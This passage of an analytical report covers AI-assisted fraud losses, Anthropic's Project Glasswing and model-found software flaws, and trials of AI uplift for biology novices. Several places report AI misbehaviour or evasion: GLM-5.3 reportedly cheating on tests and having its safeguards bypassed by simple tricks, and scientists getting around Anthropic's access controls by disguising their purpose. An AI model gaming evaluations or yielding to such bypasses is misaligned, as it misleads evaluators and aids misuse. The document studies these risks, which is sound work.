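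With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment can't establish that AI is exactly as good as an expert, because the true rates could differ by more than 20 percentage points. But the gap between tailored and mass-produced emails is too large to be due to chance, and it supports the 2018 prediction, at least for criminals who could previously produce only crude messages. A gang that already employs skilled writers would mostly save their time.

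After clicking, the victim still has to type in a password or send money, the bank has to let the payment through, and somebody has to launder the money. Hughes and colleagues are sceptical of laboratory demonstrations for this reason. They argue that what well-resourced researchers can achieve is a poor guide to what is profitable in the underground economy, where the hard part is often the dull work of managing accounts and cashing out. The experiment is good evidence that AI helps with one step of a fraud, but it doesn't show how much more money the whole fraud brings in.

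Potential victims can use the same chatbots to detect fraud. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI estimated that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others were using it to run them. The figure is encouraging, but OpenAI can count only the criminal use it recognises, and a fraudster who asks for a polite message in Spanish looks like any other customer. The company also has an obvious interest in a favourable estimate. The two uses differ in effect as well, since checking a suspicious email protects one person, while a script that a fraudster requests once may be sent to thousands.

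### What victims lost

In 2025, for the first time, the FBI counted complaints that mention AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893,346,472. The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds that year, with losses of $20.877 billion, so those mentioning AI accounted for 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses.

Fake investments account for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses. According to the FBI, fraudsters use AI to hold thousands of conversations that look different to each target, and to produce videos in which celebrities or chief executives appear to recommend a scheme. Scams that clone the voice of a relative in distress, perhaps the best-known kind of AI scam, cost victims a little over $5 million.

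The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints ($20,700). Much of the difference comes from the kinds of fraud involved, so it does not show that AI doubles what a fraudster can take. Investment fraud causes large losses with or without AI, and it makes up 19% of AI-related complaints compared with 7% of all complaints.

| Type of fraud | Average loss, AI-related complaints | Average loss, all complaints |
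|---|---|---|
| Investment | $145,000 | $118,500 |
| Confidence and romance | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Tech and customer support | $33,900 | $44,700 |

The AI-related complaints involve losses that are 22% higher within investment fraud but about a quarter lower within romance and tech-support fraud. These differences are weak evidence of how AI affects losses, because fraudsters may choose AI for particular kinds of victim, and victims decide whether to mention AI in their complaints.

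Judging by the complaints, AI also cannot account for most of the recent growth in reported losses. Losses rose by about $4.3 billion from 2024 to 2025. The FBI did not record AI-related fraud separately before 2025, but even if there had been none in 2024, AI-related losses in 2025 would explain only about a fifth of the increase.

Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and some very likely failed to spot machine-written messages, since better messages are harder to spot. We can't tell from the complaints how many victims missed them. Investment fraud of all kinds cost over $8 billion, and the FBI says the gap between that and the $632 million demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The gap doesn't demonstrate this, because it would look the same if most investment fraudsters had used no AI.

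Many victims also never report the crime. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) multiplies the FBI's figures by 7.1, because a 2017 government survey found that only about 14% of financial fraud victims reported the crime to law enforcement. This gives about $6.3 billion in AI-related losses for 2025. The federation mentions studies with reporting rates as low as 4–5%, which would imply multipliers of 20 to 25 and AI-related losses of $18–22 billion. All these estimates assume that unreported losses are as large on average as reported ones, which is doubtful because someone who loses their life savings has more reason to contact the police than someone who loses $50. The multiplier also leaves AI's share of the total at 4.3%, because it raises AI-related losses and total losses by the same factor.

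### What criminals kept

A victim's loss is larger than the benefit a criminal gets from AI, usually by a wide margin. For example, a gang might steal $1 million a year with ten workers who cost it $20,000 each, then start using AI, lay off five of them and steal $1.1 million. Its victims might report the whole $1.1 million as AI-related, but the gang would have stolen $1 million of that anyway. It gained $100,000 in extra takings and $100,000 in saved wages from AI, before paying for the software.

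These figures are invented, and the proportion would be different if AI had made the fraud possible. A beginner who could not have stolen anything without a chatbot owes all his takings to it. Hughes and colleagues found little sign of such beginners, though, and even a successful fraudster has to pay for fake accounts, advertising and laundering out of his takings. The $893 million is best read as a high estimate of what criminals gained from AI in the frauds that victims reported and recognised. It doesn't include gains from frauds that went unreported or unrecognised.

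### What lawful users and companies gained

Economists measure the benefit to users as consumer surplus, the value that people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated it for AI chatbots by asking representative samples of US adults how much money they would need to give up the tools for a month. In July 2025 the average was $98. By March 2026 it had risen to $124.50. With 98 million adult users at the first date and 115 million at the second, the total came to $116 billion and then $172 billion a year. When the team repeated the survey in July 2026, the value per user had fallen slightly, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*

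AI companies earned far less than their users gained. An article by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), puts the 2024 consumer surplus at $97 billion. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together made roughly $7 billion in US revenue from generative AI that year.

| Measure | Amount | What it leaves out or wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|
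| AI-related losses reported to the FBI, 2025 | $0.9 billion | Leaves out unreported crime and AI that victims didn't notice; includes losses that would have happened without AI |
| The same, adjusted for unreported crime | $6.3 billion | Relies on a reporting rate from 2017; still includes losses that AI did not cause |
| Four companies' US revenue from generative AI, 2024 | About $7 billion | Ignores the cost of running the models and all growth since 2024 |
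| Value to US consumers, yearly rate in July 2025 | $116 billion | Leaves out benefits to businesses, and harm to people other than the user |

Reported AI-related losses equal less than 1% of the consumer surplus. The adjusted figure equals about 5%, and the highest multiplier the federation mentions would raise that to 19%. Fraud looks much bigger compared with company revenue. The $6.3 billion is nearly as much as the four companies took in from US customers a year earlier. But revenue has grown very quickly since then, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so the losses would look smaller next to revenue from the same year.

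The consumer surplus is the largest number here and the least certain. It depends heavily on a minority of enthusiasts. In figures that Collis presented for 2024, 56% of users would have turned down $1 to give up the tools for a month, while 12% would have turned down $400. In July 2025, the median user wanted $3.40. People also tend to ask more for something they already have than they would pay to get it, which raises the estimate.

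If every user valued the tools at the median, a deliberately harsh assumption, the total for 2025 would be about $4 billion, more than four times the reported AI-related losses but less than the adjusted $6.3 billion. By March 2026 the median had risen to $11.40, and the same calculation gives nearly $16 billion. This method underestimates the real benefit, since a programmer or translator who relies on AI every day gains far more than the median user. Still, it shows that the comparison is less lopsided than a ratio of 130 to 1 suggests. I would need to be badly wrong about both the heavy users and the criminals' costs for fraudsters to gain more in total than lawful users.

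The totals also don't show how unevenly gains and losses are spread. The median user's benefit in 2025 was worth about $41 a year, while the average AI-related complaint involved a loss nearly a thousand times as large. Some fraudsters may also gain more than ordinary users do. If the $893 million had gone to 100,000 fraudsters, each would have taken about $8,900 on average, compared with an average benefit of $1,176 for a lawful user. Nobody knows how many fraudsters there were, and they probably took very unequal amounts. Hughes and colleagues describe forum members who supplement their income from fraud with low-paid manual work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fraud is making criminals rich.

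Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market release, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI. Criminals who wanted to use it mostly signed up for the same products at the same time as everyone else, so they had no head start over students or office workers. They may have had one over the banks and older people they were trying to deceive. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints in 2025 and bore 39% of the losses.

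## Giving defenders the model first: Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair their products before attackers had anything similar. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find flaws in software and write exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in, with very little human help. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. ChatGPT, by contrast, had become available to fraudsters, banks and pensioners on the same day. If Project Glasswing works, developers can partly choose the order in which a dangerous capability spreads, and ruthless actors need not get it first.

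Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists some of the flaws the model found early on. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was a 16-year-old bug in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

The model's lead over others depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests and puts the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits. Its improvement in finding flaws is less clear, because Glasswing also sharply increased spending on looking for them. The lead maintainer of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws in curl than earlier AI tools.

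### Who got access, and on what terms

The twelve launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic. They could use the model for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

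On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and feared that some would release them without safeguards.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

A defender head start is a period when defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have. Before it ends, someone must find a flaw, write a fix and distribute it, and users must install it. The work can stall at any step.

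Even finding flaws takes human labour, because people have to check what the model reports. In its first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 findings in more than 1,000 open-source projects by 22 May. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those. About 91% were real flaws, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

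Then a programmer has to write the fix. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average. Some maintainers, the people who look after open-source software, asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, though many of those reports were recent.

Distributing a fix is risky because it can show attackers where the flaw was. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws with public fixes on GitHub. For 97% of them, the fix appeared before the flaw was officially disclosed, by a median of 18 days. Anyone who compared the old and new code during that time could work out the flaw and attack people who hadn't updated.

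Installation is often the slowest step, and attackers move quickly. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study of 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 that attackers exploited either before or after disclosure. The average time to exploitation was five days. An older study of 18 flaws found that attacks increased up to 100,000-fold after disclosure. A hospital that installs updates once a month would be exposed for weeks, so a programme that publishes many more flaws could help attackers, at least for a time.

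### What changed at the firms with access

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) tested whether that happened. He compared 13 firms that had access (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms. For each firm, he counted the flaws that appeared in public databases each month, from six months before the launch to six months after.

Mosk used Chinese firms for comparison because Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, whereas almost any large Western firm might have received access in June. Adding Russian firms didn't change the result, because they published only ten flaws in the international database over the whole period.

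The firms with access increased their disclosures by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. They had averaged 29 flaws per firm each month, and the increase was roughly 36 more. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level.

The method assumes that, without Glasswing, disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same percentage rate. If Chinese disclosures grew by 10%, those of the American firms would have too. Mosk found no significant difference in trend before the launch, and no effect when he pretended the launch had happened a year earlier. He also looked for a Chinese clampdown on disclosure, which would have made the American firms look better by comparison. Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after April, 62 a month compared with 46 before.

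The assumption is still doubtful because American firms could use other American models that Chinese firms could not, including Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate jump from February onwards, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell to about 63%. That is probably too low, because the February jump also includes the partners' early use of Mythos Preview in March. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was about 40%, but that comparison stops in May, before most of the growth. It may also include firms that had the model, as Anthropic's May report names Cloudflare, one of the 26, as a user. An increase of between 40% and 120% seems a fair estimate.

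The growth was very uneven, as Mosk's monthly averages show.

| Organisation | Before the launch | April–May 2026 | June–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 99.6 | 177.5 | 592.2 |
| Google | 70.0 | 267.0 | 671.0 |
| Apple | 56.3 | 59.0 | 128.8 |
| Linux Foundation | 8.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Oracle (not a launch partner) | 27.9 | 67.0 | 718.5 |

The firms' own security teams found about 4 flaws per firm each month before they had access to Mythos Preview and 32 afterwards. This is the best evidence that the model helped, though AI tools available to everyone probably contributed too. Outside researchers, who did not have the model, account for about 42% of the total increase in flaws found at these firms, and most of that came from newcomers. Established researchers who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than researchers with no such history, but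 about two and a half times as many in other vendors' code, so some of the benefit may have reached companies outside the programme.

The extra work did not visibly slow repairs. Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to vendors and notes when they ship a fix. Relative to other vendors, the firms with access took no longer to ship fixes than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Suppliers of Linux systems, who had no access to the model, still passed on fixes within a median of one day. But a flaw enters these records only once somebody has fixed and disclosed it, so a growing backlog of unfixed flaws would not show up.

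### Fewer flaws exploited, or just more flaws disclosed

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But the partners still disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, the same as before the launch.

Suppose a firm discloses 100 flaws and attackers exploit 3 of them. If it then discloses 300 and attackers still exploit 3, the share exploited falls from 3% to 1%, but the firm's customers suffer just as many attacks. Mosk found essentially this pattern, though he calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established.

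The added flaws looked as dangerous as earlier ones on a standard scoring system, and publishing them could have given attackers many new targets. Apparently it didn't, at least in the first three months, which is still good news. It is harder to say whether Glasswing prevented any attacks. Attackers might never have found the extra flaws, in which case fixing them prevented nothing. Or they might have found them a year later with a better model, in which case the benefit is still to come. Before the launch, attackers had already prepared most of the exploits they used in the first months after it, so Mosk expects any prevention to appear late. His counts are also too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks, and he did not observe whether users installed the fixes.

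### The dispute over 217 fixes

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) judges the project much more harshly. VulnCheck is a security firm whose catalogue supplied part of Mosk's data on exploited flaws. On 9 November, the firm reported that Anthropic's public ledger contained 37,966 findings, only 217 of them labelled "fixed". Since early September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

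These figures don't contradict Mosk's, because the ledger covers different software. It tracks flaws that Anthropic's own scans found in open-source projects, starting with the 23,019 findings announced in May. Anthropic separately counts the flaws that its partners find in their own products, so when Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, Mosk's count goes up but the ledger doesn't change. Microsoft can assign paid engineers to fix Windows, while Anthropic can only send a report to an open-source project and hope that somebody there has time to act on it.

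The ledger also makes the repair rate look worse than it is. Most of the 37,966 findings are the model's own reports, which maintainers had not seen and so could not have been expected to act on. The ledger undercounts fixes, too. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws in September while its ledger showed 202. Anthropic had warned in May that it was probably undercounting, since some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it.

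| Fixes | Compared with | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 217 (ledger, November) | All 37,966 findings | 0.6% |
| 202 (ledger, September) | About 2,560 findings that had reached a maintainer | 8% |
| 421 (dashboard, September) | The same 2,560 | 16% |

Even 16% is a poor result five months after the launch. VulnCheck is right that Anthropic finds flaws far faster than open-source projects can fix them.

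It also questions the quality of the findings. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic has since introduced a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Of 34 published reports about curl, its maintainers rejected 19, accepted six as low-severity flaws and had not yet assessed nine.

VulnCheck also points out that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the flaws were of little use to attackers, but a successful programme would produce the same low number, because it aims to fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

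The ledger's duplicates are more worrying. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,650. This suggests that other people are finding the same flaws independently, and attackers could do so too while thousands of findings wait for review. Some of the duplicates may be good news, if another researcher reported the flaw first and the project fixed it.

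### Fixes written by AI

Maintainers would have less to do if AI could write the fixes reliably. Off-by-1 Labs, the research group of password manager 1Password, tested this with ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* reports that the team chose six complex flaws in widely used software, including Linux and Google Chrome. The researchers generated 6,480 fixes and set aside 400 flagged attempts.

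noze's *Model-generated patches* gives the results for the remaining 6,080. Only 26.0% repaired the flaw without changing how the software behaved. Another 20.1% repaired it but changed the software's behaviour, and 53.9% failed or introduced a new flaw. More than a third of the successful fixes blocked only the demonstration attack and left the underlying cause in place, so a slightly different attack might still work.

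At that rate, a maintainer who asked for 100 fixes would get 26 good ones, but would have to examine all 100 to find them. A bad fix that goes unnoticed can be worse than a late fix, because everyone believes the flaw is gone.

The test probably underestimated what a careful team can achieve. The models made thousands of attempts, but at only six flaws, and the researchers chose hard ones. In some trials they also gave the models wrong information about the cause or the remedy. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* acknowledges feedback that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back, and suggests testing stronger verification next. Anthropic reports that customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code, but doesn't say how many of those patches were sound.

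### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI caught up first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* mentioned reports that the company was about six months behind. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that by 23 June OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on key tests. This did little for criminals, because OpenAI offered its less restricted cyber models only to vetted professionals, and the arrival of an open-weight model mattered far more to them.

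The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured that delay in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the delay had been six to ten months. If the four-to-seven-month delay applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November.

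It appeared at the early end of that range. The Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company withheld the model's parameters for two weeks of safety checks before publishing them. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Z.ai's own figures, which put GLM-5.3 about level with Mythos 5 on a test built around known flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but well behind it at writing exploits (54.4% against 78.0%).

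Anthropic's researchers report that GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of trials and the original Mythos Preview in 6%, while earlier models such as Claude Opus 4.6 never did (quoted in Willison, 2026). The trials covered only 100 tasks, so the difference could easily be chance. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) adds that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and concludes that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in the hands of malicious actors.

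Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying a free rival as dangerous, but outside testing partly supports that portrayal. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw the model succeed at multi-stage attacks. The model also cheated in some tests, so its scores may overstate its abilities.

The head start over criminals therefore lasted a little under five months from the launch, or up to about six for partners who began in March. The organisations that joined on 2 June had less than three months. Vendors commonly get 90 days to fix a flaw before its details become public. A vendor that used all 90 days would have had to learn of the flaw by 30 May to publish the fix before GLM-5.3 was available, and its customers would still have had to install it.

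A longer head start would have done little against the ARTEX attacks, because no software maker can fix a customer's weak password or abandoned account.

### Who was left out

Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview then. A small firm that runs standard software could still benefit, because Microsoft's fixes reach it as ordinary updates. But nobody used the model to check the firm's own website or the old booking system a contractor wrote for it.

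Volunteer maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme, but they were mainly short of time, and Glasswing took up more of it. Anthropic donated $4 million, 4% of what it set aside for running the model. More money for people to review and repair code would probably have helped open-source software more than another 10,000 findings.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe objects that Anthropic kept its best model from most defenders while open-weight models gave attackers nearly the same abilities. This was an exaggeration in June, when GLM-5.2 appeared. Mosk cites a US government test of exploit writing in which GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview 57.2. The objection became much stronger at the end of August, when GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download. Anthropic didn't expand its programme for vetted security professionals until 6 October,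 more than five weeks later. An unrestricted release in April would have been worse, since Anthropic believed that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. But Anthropic could have admitted vetted defenders faster.

All twelve launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. The project then expanded to other countries, but in June a US export-control order suspended access to two later Anthropic models, which showed that foreign participants couldn't count on keeping their access. The project never included companies under Chinese or Russian control. There is a security argument for excluding even Chinese companies that behave well, because Chinese law requires vendors to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days.

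The exclusion also affects their customers around the world. Lenovo laptops and TP-Link routers are common outside China, and their makers had to search for flaws with weaker tools. Mosk notes that the exploited flaws in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras, which attackers infect in large numbers and link into networks. They can then use those networks to attack other targets, including companies that had Mythos Preview.

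## Whether AI help makes novices capable in a biology laboratory

An attacker can use a working exploit within minutes of obtaining it, but a biological weapon has to be made by hand, from material that spoils if handled badly. A chatbot can explain the procedure but can't carry it out. So biology is a hard test of Amodei's fear that access to AI can give people with harmful aims the ability to achieve them.

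### A trial with 153 beginners

The largest public experiment on this question took place near Boston in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the web, and the other 76 to use the web alone.

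Both groups then spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, four hours a day, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants received goals but no instructions, had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and couldn't ask anyone for help. The chatbot group used the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.

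The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three of the central tasks. Hardly anyone did.

| Outcome | With chatbots | Web only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
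| Typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The chatbot group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and came closest to a clear lead in growing cells. The P value of 0.059 means that if chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least this large about 6% of the time, just above the usual cut-off of 5%. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the P value fell below the cut-off. That result would be weak evidence by itself, since researchers who compare several tasks in two ways will sometimes get one like it by chance. But chatbots probably did help beginners to get started, because the chatbot group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the later tasks.

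The chatbots helped much less with assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong answers. Beginners can't easily spot such mistakes, and neither could the beginners on the hacking forums. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot. Over the weeks, chatbot users lost some confidence in the tools, while the people without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

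### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the chatbot could have cut a novice's chance of finishing by about three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. "No significant difference" means only that the trial couldn't rule out that the chatbot had no effect.

So few participants succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned it assuming that 18.8% of the web group and 40.4% of the chatbot group would finish. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

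The trial is evidence against very large effects. If chatbots in mid-2025 had turned most beginners into competent virologists, far more than four people would have finished. Even if the true ratio were 2.62, about five in six novices with AI would still have failed. The estimate for a typical task suggests a modest benefit, with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. But Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after the low completion rates were clear, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered.

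It is hard to say whether the setting made the work easier or harder than a real attempt would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't need to obtain materials in secret and never had to join the steps into one project. Making a harmless virus also falls far short of making a weapon. On the other hand, a determined person outside the experiment could study at night, ask a friend for help and continue past eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case.

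Novices gain much more from AI when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code, and access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose to about three and a half times its original level. This effect is much clearer than any in the laboratory trial. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model's score on written questions overstates what a novice can do with its help in a laboratory.

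### Newer models and Anthropic's two thresholds

Participants worked mostly with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only two weeks before the trial ended. These models are now several generations old, and anyone can probably download an equally capable open-weight model. The trial is a reasonable guide to how much that older level of AI helps a beginner. A model that makes fewer mistakes in the difficult middle steps could have a much larger effect, but we cannot calculate that effect from the 2025 results.

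In 2025, Anthropic added stronger protections to Opus 4 as a precaution. That July, while the trial was running, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat its new agent as "High capability" in biology and chemistry. Judging by the trial, both companies acted before their models could help a novice much.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, defined in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. (A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model.) A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats that model as having reached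 CB-1 but not CB-2. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2 either.

So Anthropic now assumes that its models can help novices in a way that the trial did not show. This is a cautious assumption, and repeating the trial with current models would test it far better than more written questions would.

The evidence on CB-2 comes partly from exercises with human participants. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results for the newest model. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have done the task in 16 hours without it, and in the other 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so although the model saved people a great deal of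 time, their plans probably wouldn't have worked. The model also cited studies that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2, but he complained that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have put it at CB-2. He also doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden change before it happened.

A simple example supports his doubt. Suppose a project has five steps, and a model gets each of the first four right 90% of the time but the fifth only 5% of the time. Its average score is 73%, and its chance of getting all five right is about 3%. If a new version raises the fifth step to 50%, the average rises to only 82%, but the chance of getting all five right rises tenfold, to 33%. Someone watching the average would see another modest improvement. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*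 proposes adding warning levels between the two thresholds and tying them to the removal of particular bottlenecks. That would at least direct attention to the fifth step.

The definition of CB-2 also changed in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old definition concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new one requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new version looks harder to meet. When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still placed the model below CB-2, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. A model below CB-2 can therefore still be dangerous when capable actors use it.

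Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the public version, Fable, has strong biology filters, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (Ortutay, 2026) reports the company's view that models from 2025 were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. Anthropic says it can't give the same assurance about current models.

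### Aum Shinrikyo

Before AI, the best-known attempt by a capable private group to make biological weapons was by Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo. It had thousands of followers, an estimated fortune of hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and its own laboratories. Its members included science graduates, and the head of its biological work had studied virology in graduate school. Its leader preached that an apocalyptic war was coming.

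In the first half of the 1990s the cult tried several times to make and release biological weapons, but none of these attempts caused any known deaths. Its chemical attacks were deadlier, killing eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, the year before the Tokyo attack. The cult had hoped to kill far more people.

Aum's failure shows that intent, money and university degrees together may not be enough. But if the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, one specialist with the right experience did what a rich organisation could not. CB-2 concerns that kind of expertise.

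Aum's failure should not give us much comfort today. The cult already had the premises, equipment and years of practice that a student with a chatbot lacks. It apparently needed someone to recognise what was going wrong and suggest how to fix it, and an AI system can supply good advice. It is uncertain whether a current model's advice would have been good enough, given the poor judgement that Anthropic found in Mythos 5.2. Secrecy and obedience to the leader may also have kept members from admitting mistakes, a problem that software can't do much to solve.

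### Average uplift and the rare capable attacker

The trial measured how much AI helped beginners on average, but the danger may depend more on a few people who are already close to succeeding. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 novices and five trained, well-funded groups all want to build a weapon. Even if AI helps the novices far more in relative terms, the five groups may still account for more of the danger.

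| | 1,000 novices | 5 trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success for each, without AI | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected successes without AI | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| AI multiplies the chance by | 10 | 2 |
| Expected successes with AI | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Increase due to AI | 0.009 | 0.05 |

Here, doubling the five groups' chances adds more than five times as much danger as improving all the novices' chances tenfold. AI would have to multiply the novices' chances by about fifty to add as much danger as that doubling. This is possible because the novices start so close to zero and there are so many of them, so the lower threshold matters too.

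An average can also obscure the results of a rare novice who benefits greatly from AI. If AI transformed the abilities of one beginner in 1,000, there would be only a 7% chance that the 77 participants with chatbots included even one such person. Hong and colleagues looked for kinds of participant who benefited unusually from AI and found none, but they could check only the cell-growing task because too few people completed the harder ones.

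Recent misuse cases also involve people with training. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The scientists in its biology cases got around controls on users from blocked regions and disguised the purpose of their research, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The company banned the accounts.

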